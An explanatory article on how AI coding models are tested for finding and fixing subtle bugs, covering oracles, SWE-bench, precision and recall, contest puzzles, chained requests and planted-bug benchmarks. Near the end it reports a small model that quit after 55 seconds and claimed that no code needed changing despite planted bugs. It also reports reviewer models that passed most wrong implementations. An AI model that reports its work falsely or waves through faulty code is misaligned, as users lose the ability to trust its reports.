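# Testing whether AI models can find subtle bugs in unfamiliar code and do real engineering work

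## What counts as finding a bug in unfamiliar code?

AI companies and outside researchers measure how well language models can program with coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Most benchmarks tell the model what to write or fix, but professional programmers also do work that nobody has specified. They notice bugs that no one has reported, often in code that other people wrote, and they make changes that the code's owners are willing to keep. Testing whether a model can find unreported bugs requires deciding what counts as a bug, which is difficult.

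### Bugs and oracles

A bug is behaviour that departs from what the software's makers intend. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish two meanings of the word. A failure is the event in which a system delivers incorrect service. A fault is its cause, such as a wrong line of code, and it can lie dormant until some input triggers it. They also recognise that a specification can describe the intended function badly, in which case software can follow its specification exactly and still fail.

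Nobody can therefore recognise a bug from the program's behaviour alone. They also need a way to determine the correct behaviour, which software testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where they come from. Some come from a formal specification, and testers derive others from material such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the particular program, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. When none of these works, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues also define a perfect oracle, which always gives the right answer, but they concede that it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. Every bug-finding score therefore depends on an imperfect oracle.

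### A bug that no single line gives away

Suppose a booking program has a function that takes two time intervals, a and b, and returns true if they overlap. It checks this condition:

`a_start <= b_end and b_start <= a_end`

In words, each interval must start no later than the other one ends. The project has a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test checks that the function returns true for (1,5) and (3,8). Another checks that it returns false for (1,2) and (4,6). Both tests pass.

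The documentation, which is in a different file, defines an interval as including its start and excluding its end. A meeting from 1 to 2 therefore leaves the room free for a meeting from 2 to 3. But for (1,2) and (2,3), the function checks that 1 <= 3 and 2 <= 2. Both are true, so it reports an overlap, and the second booking is wrongly refused.

Without that line of documentation, it would no longer be clear that there is a bug, since counting the end point is a sensible convention. The database PostgreSQL leaves out the end point, and users who had not read the rule thought this was a bug. The same behaviour would fix the booking program. One user reported that the database found no overlap between the single day 31 August and the period from 1 to 31 August. The developer Tom Lane (2011), in *Re: BUG #6192*, answered that the result was correct because the SQL standard leaves out the end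 point. When another user asked much the same question ten years later, Lane (2021) pointed to the manual, which gives the rule as "start <= time < end".

The booking bug is subtle because each line looks right, nothing crashes, and the fault shows only when the code is checked against a rule written down elsewhere. Real projects have plenty of bugs like it. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of unreported bugs from repositories, which are project folders that include the history of changes to their files. They accepted a bug only if it was "discoverable", which for nearly all of them meant that a reader could infer the expected behaviour from the repository itself. One accepted bug comes from Luxon, a library for handling dates. Luxon reads dates in a format set by a named internet standard, but it returned an invalid date for the time zone "UT", which the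 standard allows. Lieret and colleagues rejected a candidate from another library, Gson, whose fix converted text into a number, because no documentation promised that conversion. At the point in each project's history that the benchmark uses, the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the project's own fix was still 293 days away.

Code is unfamiliar to a model when neither the code nor its fix was in the training data, so the model has to learn the project's conventions as it works. The booking example tests very little if the model has memorised the corrected file, because it could then write the right comparison without reading the documentation. A model that relies only on general habits could miss the bug, because the faulty condition is correct wherever intervals include their end points.

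Few public tests fully meet the condition. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that models trained on internet text have probably seen tasks taken from public repositories. Lieret and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet and from each project's later history, so the models cannot look up the fix. But their repositories include NumPy and pandas, two of the most widely used Python libraries, which leading models have very likely seen.

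### Five tasks under one name

"Finding a bug" can mean several things. *DePro* (2026), a study of language models debugging competition programs, divides debugging into detecting a bug, locating it, reproducing it, explaining its root cause and fixing it.

| Task | What it takes in the booking program |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Realising that the program treats back-to-back bookings as a clash |
| Locating | Pointing to the line with the two comparisons |
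| Demonstrating | Supplying (1,2) and (2,3), for which the function returns true and should return false |
| Explaining | Tracing the wrong result to `<=`, which counts an end point that the documentation excludes |
| Repairing | Changing both `<=` signs to `<` without breaking anything that worked |

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) makes this point about chip design, and it also applies to software. A model can find the right location without identifying the cause, a plausible diagnosis can lead to a wrong repair, and a patch that passes the available checks may still break something they do not cover.

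Suppose, for example, that a programmer fixing the booking program changes only the second comparison to `<`. The function now gives the right answer for (1,2) and (2,3), but it still reports an overlap when given the same intervals in the opposite order. A test that tries only the first order would pass this incomplete fix.

Even changing both signs could be wrong in a project that follows PostgreSQL's full rule, which treats an interval with equal start and end as a single instant. Under that rule, the instant 2 overlaps the interval from 2 to 3. The original function handles this case correctly, but changing both signs breaks it.

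Detecting a bug is also different from locating it, because a model can open the right file and not notice anything wrong. Lieret and colleagues followed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through its first 140 actions in each repository. By then it had read 18.5% of the files that the projects' own fixes later changed, edited 6.2% of them, and repaired all the known bugs in only 1.7% of them.

*Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that withholds the bug report, scores locating and repairing bugs separately. Models that were better at locating bugs tended to repair more of them, and the best repaired 20.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that a model must be good at locating bugs to repair them. That is plausible, although stronger models may simply be better at both.

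### What the SWE-bench format measures

SWE-bench is the best-known test of repair on real projects, and many later benchmarks copy its format. It relies on how programmers work together on the hosting site GitHub. A commit is a recorded change to the files. An issue is a post in which anyone can ask a question, describe a problem or suggest an improvement. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can discuss and then accept ("merge") or reject.

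To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and dropped every pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, averaging 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines of code. It returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The evaluators apply the patch and run tests that the model cannot see. At least one of these tests failed on the original code. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that existing features still work. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

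The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset that OpenAI has since retired, had risen from 40% to over 80% within a year. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks that extend the format to Java and other languages, and to issues that contain images.

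The system being tested today is usually an agent, a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal to read files, run programs and edit code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. Anthropic stresses that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, and the choice of harness can make a large difference. On a sample of their repositories, Lieret and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs when run in a simple harness and 1.6% when run in OpenAI's own Codex.

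If the booking bug were a SWE-bench task, the issue might read: "Back-to-back bookings are rejected. The overlap check returns true for (1,2) and (2,3)." The writer of that issue has already detected the bug and demonstrated it with a failing input, so the model only has to locate, explain and repair it. Issues in the real benchmark can be just as helpful. OpenAI's example of a good task comes from the algebra library SymPy. The issue includes the name of the failing function, the expression that makes it fail and the error message. The hidden test uses that same expression.

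Lieret and colleagues measured how much hints help a model fix bugs. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 20 repositories containing 684 known bugs and varied the hints. With no hints, it fixed 4.8% of the bugs. Given the exact line ranges that the projects' own fixes had changed, it fixed 19.2%. Given the issue texts instead, it fixed 75.3%.

The gap between the last two figures shows that knowing where to look helped far less than knowing what was wrong. Some of the difficulty came from handling many bugs at once, since the score with line ranges rose to 39.2% when each bug got a fresh run. That is still about half the score with issue texts when a single run covered all the bugs. A high score in the SWE-bench format is good evidence that a model can repair a bug somebody has described, but weak evidence that it would have noticed the bug.

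### Counting what an agent finds

When an agent has to find bugs for itself, it submits a list of reports, and the evaluator compares them with a list of known bugs, called reference bugs. Suppose a repository has 40 reference bugs. The agent submits 25 reports, and 10 of them each match a different reference bug.

Recall is the share of the reference bugs that the agent found, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Precision is the share of its reports that match a reference bug, here 10 out of 25, or 40%. The F1 score combines the two:

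F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 31%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it penalises an agent that reports indiscriminately. An agent whose 1,000 reports happened to cover all 40 bugs would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%. The ordinary average of those is 52%, but F1 is about 8%.

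Two people rarely describe a bug in the same words, so a test also needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same bug. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, a benchmark of 2,457 bugs from 20 repositories, require each report to contain a description, the line numbers and the relevant code. A language model then judges whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also resolve the other. By that standard, "back-to-back bookings clash" and "the overlap check should use `<`" describe the same bug, while a report that the same line fails to reject negative times describes a different one.

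Real scores are much lower than those in the invented example, and models with similar F1 scores can differ in recall and precision. In Paina and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted 5,019 reports, with 15.2% recall and 8.1% precision, for an F1 score of 10.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, submitted 8,285 reports, with 20.8% recall and 6.7% precision, for an F1 score of 10.2%. A team that wants to find as many of the known bugs as possible would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while a team short of people to read the reports would prefer DeepSeek. The reports not counted as correct were not necessarily false, because a reference list never contains every bug in the code.

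## What do coding puzzles and one-shot app tests leave out?

Few people judge a coding model by how many unreported bugs it finds in a large repository, because that takes a lot of computing and the results are hard to grade. Coding puzzles and one-shot app tests are simpler and far more popular. In a coding puzzle, the model writes a short program to solve a fully stated problem. In a one-shot app test, it builds a game, an animation or a web page from a single prompt, and people look at the result.

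### Puzzles

HumanEval established the usual method for testing models' coding, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper behind a later repository benchmark. It has 164 handwritten problems, each calling for one Python function, and evaluators run the model's function against tests. Once leading models could solve nearly all such problems, evaluators turned to programming contests. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls LiveCodeBench the standard comparator. It is a growing collection of contest problems labelled with their release dates, so evaluators can pick problems newer than a model's training data.

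*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao et al., 2026) reprints a typical contest problem. The program receives a list of up to 100,000 whole numbers and may replace any run of neighbouring numbers with their sum, any number of times. It must return the length of the longest list it can make in which no number is smaller than the one before. For 5, 2, 2 the answer is 1. The problem statement gives the rule, the permitted inputs and worked examples. The hard part is inventing a method that is correct and fast enough.

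That is a real skill, and puzzles make it easy to measure. There is no project to install, a computer marks the answers, and every model gets the same questions. Contests also let researchers compare models directly with people.

By late 2026 the best AI systems had overtaken the best people in programming contests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July and scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 at that summer's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, where the top contestant scored 498.27.

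Strong contest results are no longer limited to the largest models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Training aimed at contests raised the score of Ginsburg's smaller model on those problems from 130 points to 291, and the score reached 468 when the model could also generate, evaluate and refine many solutions.

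### One-shot apps

One of the best-known one-shot prompts is for an animation of ten balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon. The comparison site Artificial Analysis shows different models' animations side by side in *Balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon*. Another prompt on the site is for Minesweeper with watermelons instead of mines. These tests are appealing because anyone can write a prompt, the answer arrives in minutes, and people can see that a ball has fallen through a wall without reading any code. They do show whether a model can turn a vague request into a complete program that runs and looks good.

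It's harder to say where frontier models stand, since people judge the animations by eye, without a common score. Small hobby tests give some idea. In aigamingdev's *18 LLMs Build a 3D Game*, 12 of 18 models produced a working game. The failures included syntax errors and output that broke off before the end. One program called a graphics function incorrectly after the graphics system had started, so checking for a successful start was not enough to catch the error. A person found it by seeing a blank screen.

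Looking at an application works well for catching a blank screen, but much less well for catching a scoring rule that goes wrong at level nine. *Vibe Code Bench* uses a stricter grader, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent works through 964 sequences of actions, 10,131 steps in all, on applications built from 100 specifications. This is a big improvement in grading, but the models still build every application from scratch.

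### The booking program as a puzzle and as an app

If a contest organiser turned the booking program into a puzzle, they would have to specify whether an interval includes its end point, because otherwise two answers would be defensible. A model that reads "the end is excluded" will easily write `<`. The puzzle also has no second file to consult and no existing function that looks correct but is wrong.

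A one-shot app test might use the prompt "make a page for booking meeting rooms". The model chooses the convention itself and has no earlier files to contradict. Somebody trying out the page would probably enter two meetings that clearly overlap, see the second one refused, and be satisfied. They would notice a problem with back-to-back meetings only if they happened to book two in a row.

Some one-shot tests even forbid the model from checking its work. The prompt for Artificial Analysis' *BenchGarden*, which asks for a 3D garden, says not to carry out any separate "validation, testing, review, profiling, or repair phase", although professional programmers spend much of their day on those activities.

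In both kinds of test, the evaluator usually discards the program after grading it, so nobody builds a cancellation feature or a monthly report on top of a faulty overlap check. In a real project they would, and several features might depend on the mistake before anyone noticed it. Two studies from 2026 cover some of what these tests leave out. One tests whether models can recognize errors in code that looks right, and the other tests what happens when models build on their own mistakes.

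### Finding the fault in a nearly correct program

Bansal and colleagues built VIBEPASS from LiveCodeBench problems. They collected wrong solutions written by language models and kept those that passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The median program passed 71%. They excluded programs that crashed, since a crash is easy to notice. Most of the remaining faults were missed edge cases, wrong conditions and off-by-one errors, much like the booking bug. The final set has 173 faulty programs for 76 problems, each paired with a correct solution written by a person.

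The model receives the problem and a faulty program, and has to write a test, made up of an input and the expected output, that exposes the fault. The test counts only if the problem permits the input, the faulty program gets it wrong, and the correct program gives the expected output. For the booking program, (1,2) and (2,3) with the expected output "false" would count. The pair (1,5) and (3,8) is permitted but wouldn't count, because the faulty program handles it correctly.

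Across 12 models, 86.4% of the inputs were permitted. Only 63.8% made the faulty and correct programs produce different outputs, and 61.3% also came with the right expected output. Nearly all the failures came from choosing the input, because a model that found one exposing the fault could usually work out the correct output.

In that version, the models were told the program was faulty. In a second version, they first had to decide whether it was faulty, and the share of complete successes fell to 49.9%. The table compares these results with how often the same models solved the problems from scratch.

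| Model | Solved the problem itself | Exposed a fault it was told about | Noticed and exposed a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6% | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 52.0% | 17.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.1% | 61.3% | 49.9% |

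Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at writing solutions but ranked eighth at noticing and exposing faults. Sonnet 4.6 ranked second at noticing and exposing faults, although it solved far fewer problems than Gemini. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reasoning about faults does not scale with general coding ability.

Their figures support the narrower claim that puzzle scores separated weak models from strong ones but did not help pick the best fault-finder among the strong ones. Across all 12 models, the correlation between solving problems and exposing known faults is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. But that depends on the four weakest models, which solved fewer than half the problems. Among the other eight, the correlation is about −0.1. Eight is a small sample, and all of these models have since been superseded.

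Bansal and colleagues also had models repair the programs. The models fixed 47.6% on average when told only that there was a fault, but 41.6% when they first had to write their own test. This may be because a test that misses the fault misleads the model during the repair. The drop disappeared when the models' tests did expose the fault, which fits this explanation.

The second version of the VIBEPASS test included only faulty programs, so it couldn't measure how often models call correct programs faulty. The models correctly called 71.4% of the programs faulty, but a model that always answered "faulty" would have scored 100%.

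### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before the next request. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request is for a change the project's developers really made, and a language model wrote the description from the tests the developers added with that change.

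The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. When the agent decides it has finished, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything earlier requests required. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the last one succeeded. Cuadron and Gupta call an undetected failure a "silent miss".

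Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, completing 39.2%.

The drop from 95% to 51% would not be surprising even if mistakes had no effect on later work. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of completing them all. In Cuadron and Gupta's runs, 39% of attempts finished without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% figure is higher because agents sometimes repaired the damage by the end of the chain. The evidence that one mistake leads to another therefore has to come from their controlled comparisons.

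For the first comparison, they gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until it passed its tests. If agents wrote code that was hard to extend, they should have done worse on their own version. They did, but only by 1 percentage point on average, and by 3.6 points for the worst-affected model. This is good evidence against blaming code quality, at least for the projects where the comparison was possible. In 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, the agent never produced a fully passing version to compare, and those were presumably the harder projects.

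Cuadron and Gupta then looked at requests that followed a silent miss, counting only failures of the new request's own tests so that an old failure could not count twice. The failure rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points, partly because difficult requests tend to follow one another. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often. Since the requests were the same, the broken code must explain that difference.

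When the agents repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been right all along. They had one chance to fix each miss, after a message saying only that verification had failed, and they repaired between a third and a half of them. Starting afresh without the message did not help. Over whole chains, giving the message after every failure raised completion from 51% to 59%, although the agents also broke more of the existing tests. For the two models that received repeated rejections, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of "verification failed".

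Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could supply the message. They paired wrong implementations with correct ones of the same request by the same model, and had each of the ten models review 2,180 of them. Including correct implementations let them measure false alarms as well as missed mistakes. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These mistakes may be unusually hard to see, because most had already passed the checks of the agent that made them.

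BOBA-Bench includes existing code and the consequences of earlier mistakes, which puzzles leave out, but it still lacks other parts of real engineering work. The projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code when the first chain begins. The requests are detailed, with a median length of 493 words, so the agent seldom has to discover an unstated convention. No person has yet reviewed the request descriptions, and two models that attempted an earlier wording never solved about a fifth of the requests. Some of the silent misses could therefore be due to flawed descriptions. Such flaws are unlikely to explain much, because agents working through the chains passed those requests only slightly less often than the rest.

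### Do puzzle scores predict work on real projects?

A test can leave out most of a job and still predict which models will do the job well. If performance on both puzzles and repository work depends only on general ability, the models that are best at puzzles should also be best at working in repositories, and puzzles would be good enough for choosing between models.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct check in *Before They Can Solve*. They wanted to know which models were worth expensive further training as agents. They took ten base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and compared their scores on simple tests with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished versions. They measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

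The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and about 0.46 for LiveCodeBench. It was 0.83 for RepoBench, in which the model continues a piece of code using context from other files in the repository. With only ten models, a rank correlation needs to be above roughly 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only RepoBench exceeds that, even though it involves no tools and no bug reports. The puzzle scores were bunched near the top, which makes their order unreliable. The study also compares models before and after a good deal of training, so the puzzle scores of finished models might be better predictors.

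A model that can win a coding contest may still miss most of the bugs in an ordinary library. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, the model behind the AtCoder world final victory was comparable to GPT-5.6. OpenAI has stressed that its contest systems get no special training for each competition. When Lieret and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol repositories without hints, it fixed 4.8% of the known bugs. The comparison is rough because the AtCoder system had extra computing power for each problem, while the bug hunt covered many bugs at once.

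Tests on real repositories are closer to real engineering work, but a higher score on them doesn't necessarily mean more finished work either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studies what happened when developers lost access to a higher-scoring model. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the GitHub pull requests of 297 of these users with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

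Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), which is compatible with no effect and rules out a large one on this measure. But merging is a lenient standard here, since the developers had merged 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests themselves. Before the model came out, the Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. A better model had little room to raise that figure, which would not have reflected any bugs the model avoided.

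## How well do models find bugs that were planted on purpose?

When evaluators plant bugs in working code, they have a complete list of those bugs and can calculate what share of them a model finds. Records of merged pull requests cannot show how many bugs a model missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

### Planting a bug

Suppose an evaluator has the repaired booking program, in which both comparisons use `<`. Planting the old bug again and testing a model on it takes six steps:

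1. Choose working code, with tests that pass.
2. Change it. Here, the evaluator turns both `<` signs into `<=`.
3. Confirm that the behaviour has changed. For (1,2) and (2,3), the original program returns false and the changed one returns true.
4. Remove the traces of the edit. The project's history must not record it, and a test for back-to-back bookings would now fail and lead the model straight to the bug, so the evaluator has to take that test out.
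5. Give the model the changed project and let it search.
6. Match the model's reports to the list of planted bugs.

An evaluator can plant a new bug whenever the old ones become known, so models can be tested on bugs that weren't in their training data. The original code may have been, though, and a model that has memorised it could spot the line that differs.

The fourth step is also easy to get wrong, because if every function in a file has a test except one, the missing test is a clue to where the bug is.

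### Mutations, including some that change nothing

A mutation is a small change made to a program by a fixed rule, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and the changed program is called a mutant. Software testers normally use mutants to check a test suite. If no test fails on a mutant, the suite has a gap. Mutation also suits testing whether models can find bugs, because a script can produce thousands of bugs and record the exact line of each.

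Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave just like the original code. For example, a loop might start a counter `i` at 0, add 1 each time round, and continue while `i < n`, where `n` is a positive whole number. If the condition is changed to `i != n`, the loop still stops when `i` reaches `n`. If this mutant is included in the list of planted bugs, a model that correctly reports no bug loses a point.

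One input that gives different results in the original program and the mutant proves that the two are not equivalent. Passing every test does not prove that they are equivalent, because the tests may not include such an input, and no general procedure can decide equivalence for all programs. The safe policy is to keep only mutants for which such an input is known, though this will exclude some real but very subtle bugs.

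### Bugs written by language models and by people

Bugs planted by a rule can look arbitrary because the rule ignores what the program is for, whereas a language model can write a change that fits the surrounding code. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, cite an earlier comparison on Java programs in which changes written by models behaved more like real bugs than changes made by rules. But more of the models' changes failed to compile or left the program's behavior unchanged.

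Models that plant bugs can also leave clues to them in the code. DebugBench, a benchmark whose bugs came from GPT-4, includes a comment reading "Here is the bug" and a variable whose value reveals that a bug has been introduced. More than half of its faulty Python programs (832 of 1,414) contain errors that prevent Python from parsing the file.

*Bug In the Code Stack* (2024) planted syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, in large amounts of Python code and tested whether models could find them. Python itself rejects a file with a syntax error, usually pointing to the line. Finding one in a long file tests whether a model can pick out a detail, but it takes no understanding of what the program should do.

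Szalontai and colleagues wanted to make more realistic bugs at scale. From an archive of submissions to coding problems, they collected 10,310 pairs of programs, each with a rejected attempt and a similar accepted one by the same person. The difference between the two often shows a real mistake. They used the pairs to train a 13-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into working programs. The model writes an edit that marks which lines to remove and which to add, because models asked for the buggy program itself often returned the original unchanged.

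They then generated ten corrupted versions of each of 3,438 working programs. They discarded duplicates and any versions that Python could not parse, that had changed too much, or that still passed all their tests. The remaining 12,629 faulty programs, about 37% of those generated, make up the MegaBugFix benchmark.

All 13 open models tested, none larger than 32 billion parameters, scored lower on MegaBugFix than on three older benchmarks. To check that the planted bugs were realistic, the researchers trained four very small models on MegaBugFix, and these became better at fixing bugs in two other benchmarks. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they compared each model only with the same model before the training, and training on cruder bugs might have helped as well.

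MegaBugFix shows that automatic planting can produce thousands of confirmed bugs without obvious traces. It is much weaker evidence of how well models find deep bugs in unfamiliar projects, because the median program is 11 lines long and the models are told that it needs fixing. It also discards every altered program that passes the tests, which excludes the bugs that a project's tests would miss, and those are the ones most worth finding. An evaluator with a large project can avoid this by confirming each bug with an extra test and then hiding that test from the model.

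An expert can plant bugs that would be hard to generate with a fixed rule. In the booking program, an expert could leave the overlap check unchanged and alter the code that imports meetings from another calendar, so that it gives each meeting's end time as its last minute instead of the first minute after it. Each file would look sensible by itself. But such bugs take an expert time to write, and a set of them reflects one person's idea of what is hard to find.

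### Harmless rewrites

Evaluators can also leave a planted bug in place and change the code around it. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) used this method to test how well models understand code. They started with 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a description of its purpose, and put a fault into one line of each. The model was given the description and the faulty program and had to give the faulty line's number.

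An earlier version of the study, which covered nine models, breaks the results down by type of fault. The table covers two of the best-known models.

| Planted fault | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Python | GPT-4o, Python | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Java | GPT-4o, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sign swapped, such as `+` for `-` | 85.8% | 68.2% | 73.3% | 15.4% |
| Function made to return too early | 83.3% | 74.6% | 70.8% | 36.4% |
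| Loop runs one step too many or too few | 16.0% | 14.4% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 9.9% | 6.9% | 48.8% | 13.6% |

These models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what current ones can do. The differences between the rows matter more for designing a test. In Python, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a misplaced return about five times as often as an off-by-one error, so an evaluator could have made the same model look strong or weak by choosing the mutation rules. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the easier faults stood out in the text. A return statement in the middle of a function, with more code after it, looks odd even to someone who doesn't know what the function does.

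Some of the harder tasks may also have been unfair, because a short description might not specify details such as how many times a loop should run. Haroon and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only faults that at least one model had located. But this filter could still keep an ambiguous task if a model guessed correctly, and it would remove any fair task that was too hard for every model.

In the second stage, the researchers took the programs in which a model had located the fault and rewrote them without changing their behavior. They added code that never runs, gave variables misleading names, replaced comments with false ones, or changed the order of the functions. Then they asked the model to find the same fault again. Over the whole study, which grew to ten models and 750,013 tasks, the models failed in 78% of cases.

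One example is a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the planted bug in a loop that checks one of the diagonals. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function and the variable for the board, and added a comment that the code counted queens. After these changes, the model instead flagged a harmless line that stores the results.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the rewrites. The second stage included only programs that a model had already got right, and some of those answers must have been lucky, so the model would have got a few wrong on a second attempt even if the programs hadn't changed.

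False comments could also mislead a programmer, because comments tell a reader what the code is meant to do. That explanation doesn't apply to dead code, which never runs, yet adding it lowered models' success more than false comments or misleading names did. In the earlier version of the study, models found the fault again in 18.5% of programs with added dead code, 24.6% of those with false comments and 28.7% of those with misleading names.

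A bug's position in the program also mattered. Of the faults that models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last quarter. Models like these will therefore score higher if an evaluator plants most bugs near the top of files.

### Bug Hunt Bench

The programs in those studies were short enough to fit into one prompt. *Bug Hunt Bench*, by an individual author, Huryn, tests recent agents on whole projects. Huryn hid 105 bugs in two codebases written in TypeScript, a language widely used for web applications. One is a code editor extension with about 28,000 lines and 45 bugs, and the other is an online learning platform with about 60,000 lines and 60 bugs. Most of the bugs are past mistakes that the projects' own developers had fixed and Huryn put back.

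Each agent gets the same prompt and one attempt at each project. The prompt says that the code contains planted bugs, that the existing tests pass anyway, and that some tests that would have caught a bug no longer work. The agent has to fix the bugs it finds. A judge model then compares the changed code with a hidden answer key. The judge isn't told which model made the changes, and it is never the model being tested or one closely related to it. Describing a bug without fixing it gets no credit, so the scores are lower than recall would be if describing a bug were enough.

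The table gives averages from Huryn's data as of 8 October 2026, over two runs for Haiku and three for every other model. The top three models ran at the "max" reasoning setting.

| Model | Planted bugs fixed, out of 105 | Lowest and highest run | Other real bugs fixed | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.3 | 43 and 57 | 26.3 | $154.03 | 287 minutes |
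| GPT-6 Astra | 45.0 | 40 and 48 | 55.0 | $33.03 | 90 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.3 | 42 and 47 | 65.3 | $5.88 | 139 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | $2.22 | 17 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.3 | $0.11 | 4 minutes |

The highest-scoring model left about half of the planted bugs unfixed, and 29 of the 105 have never been fixed by any model in any run. Still, progress has been fast. Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, fixed 9 at the same setting. However, it ran in an older version of the harness and had to condense its working notes partway through, which may have held it back.

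Sonnet 5.5 fixed 36 bugs in all three of its runs and 64 in at least one, so running it again would help a team that could afford to. It already costs 26 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for seven more bugs. These costs are estimates from list prices, except for gpt-oss-120b, where Huryn had the actual bill. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since Sonnet 5.5's worst run scored below the best runs of both OpenAI models.

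Part of Sonnet 5.5's score seems to come from persistence. In its first run on the editor extension, it wrote its report after 66 minutes, then kept checking and revising for another 129. According to that report, it wrote a test for each fix and confirmed that the test failed without the fix. By contrast, the small model gpt-oss-20b stopped work on the extension after 55 seconds. It reported that the tests passed and that no code needed changing, despite a warning in the prompt that passing tests proved nothing.

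A list of planted bugs can miss other real bugs in the code, as the column of other real bugs shows. GPT-6.1 Sol fixed more unplanted bugs than planted ones. If Huryn had counted every fix outside his list as a false alarm, the model's precision would have been at most 40%, even though the judge had accepted those fixes as genuine.

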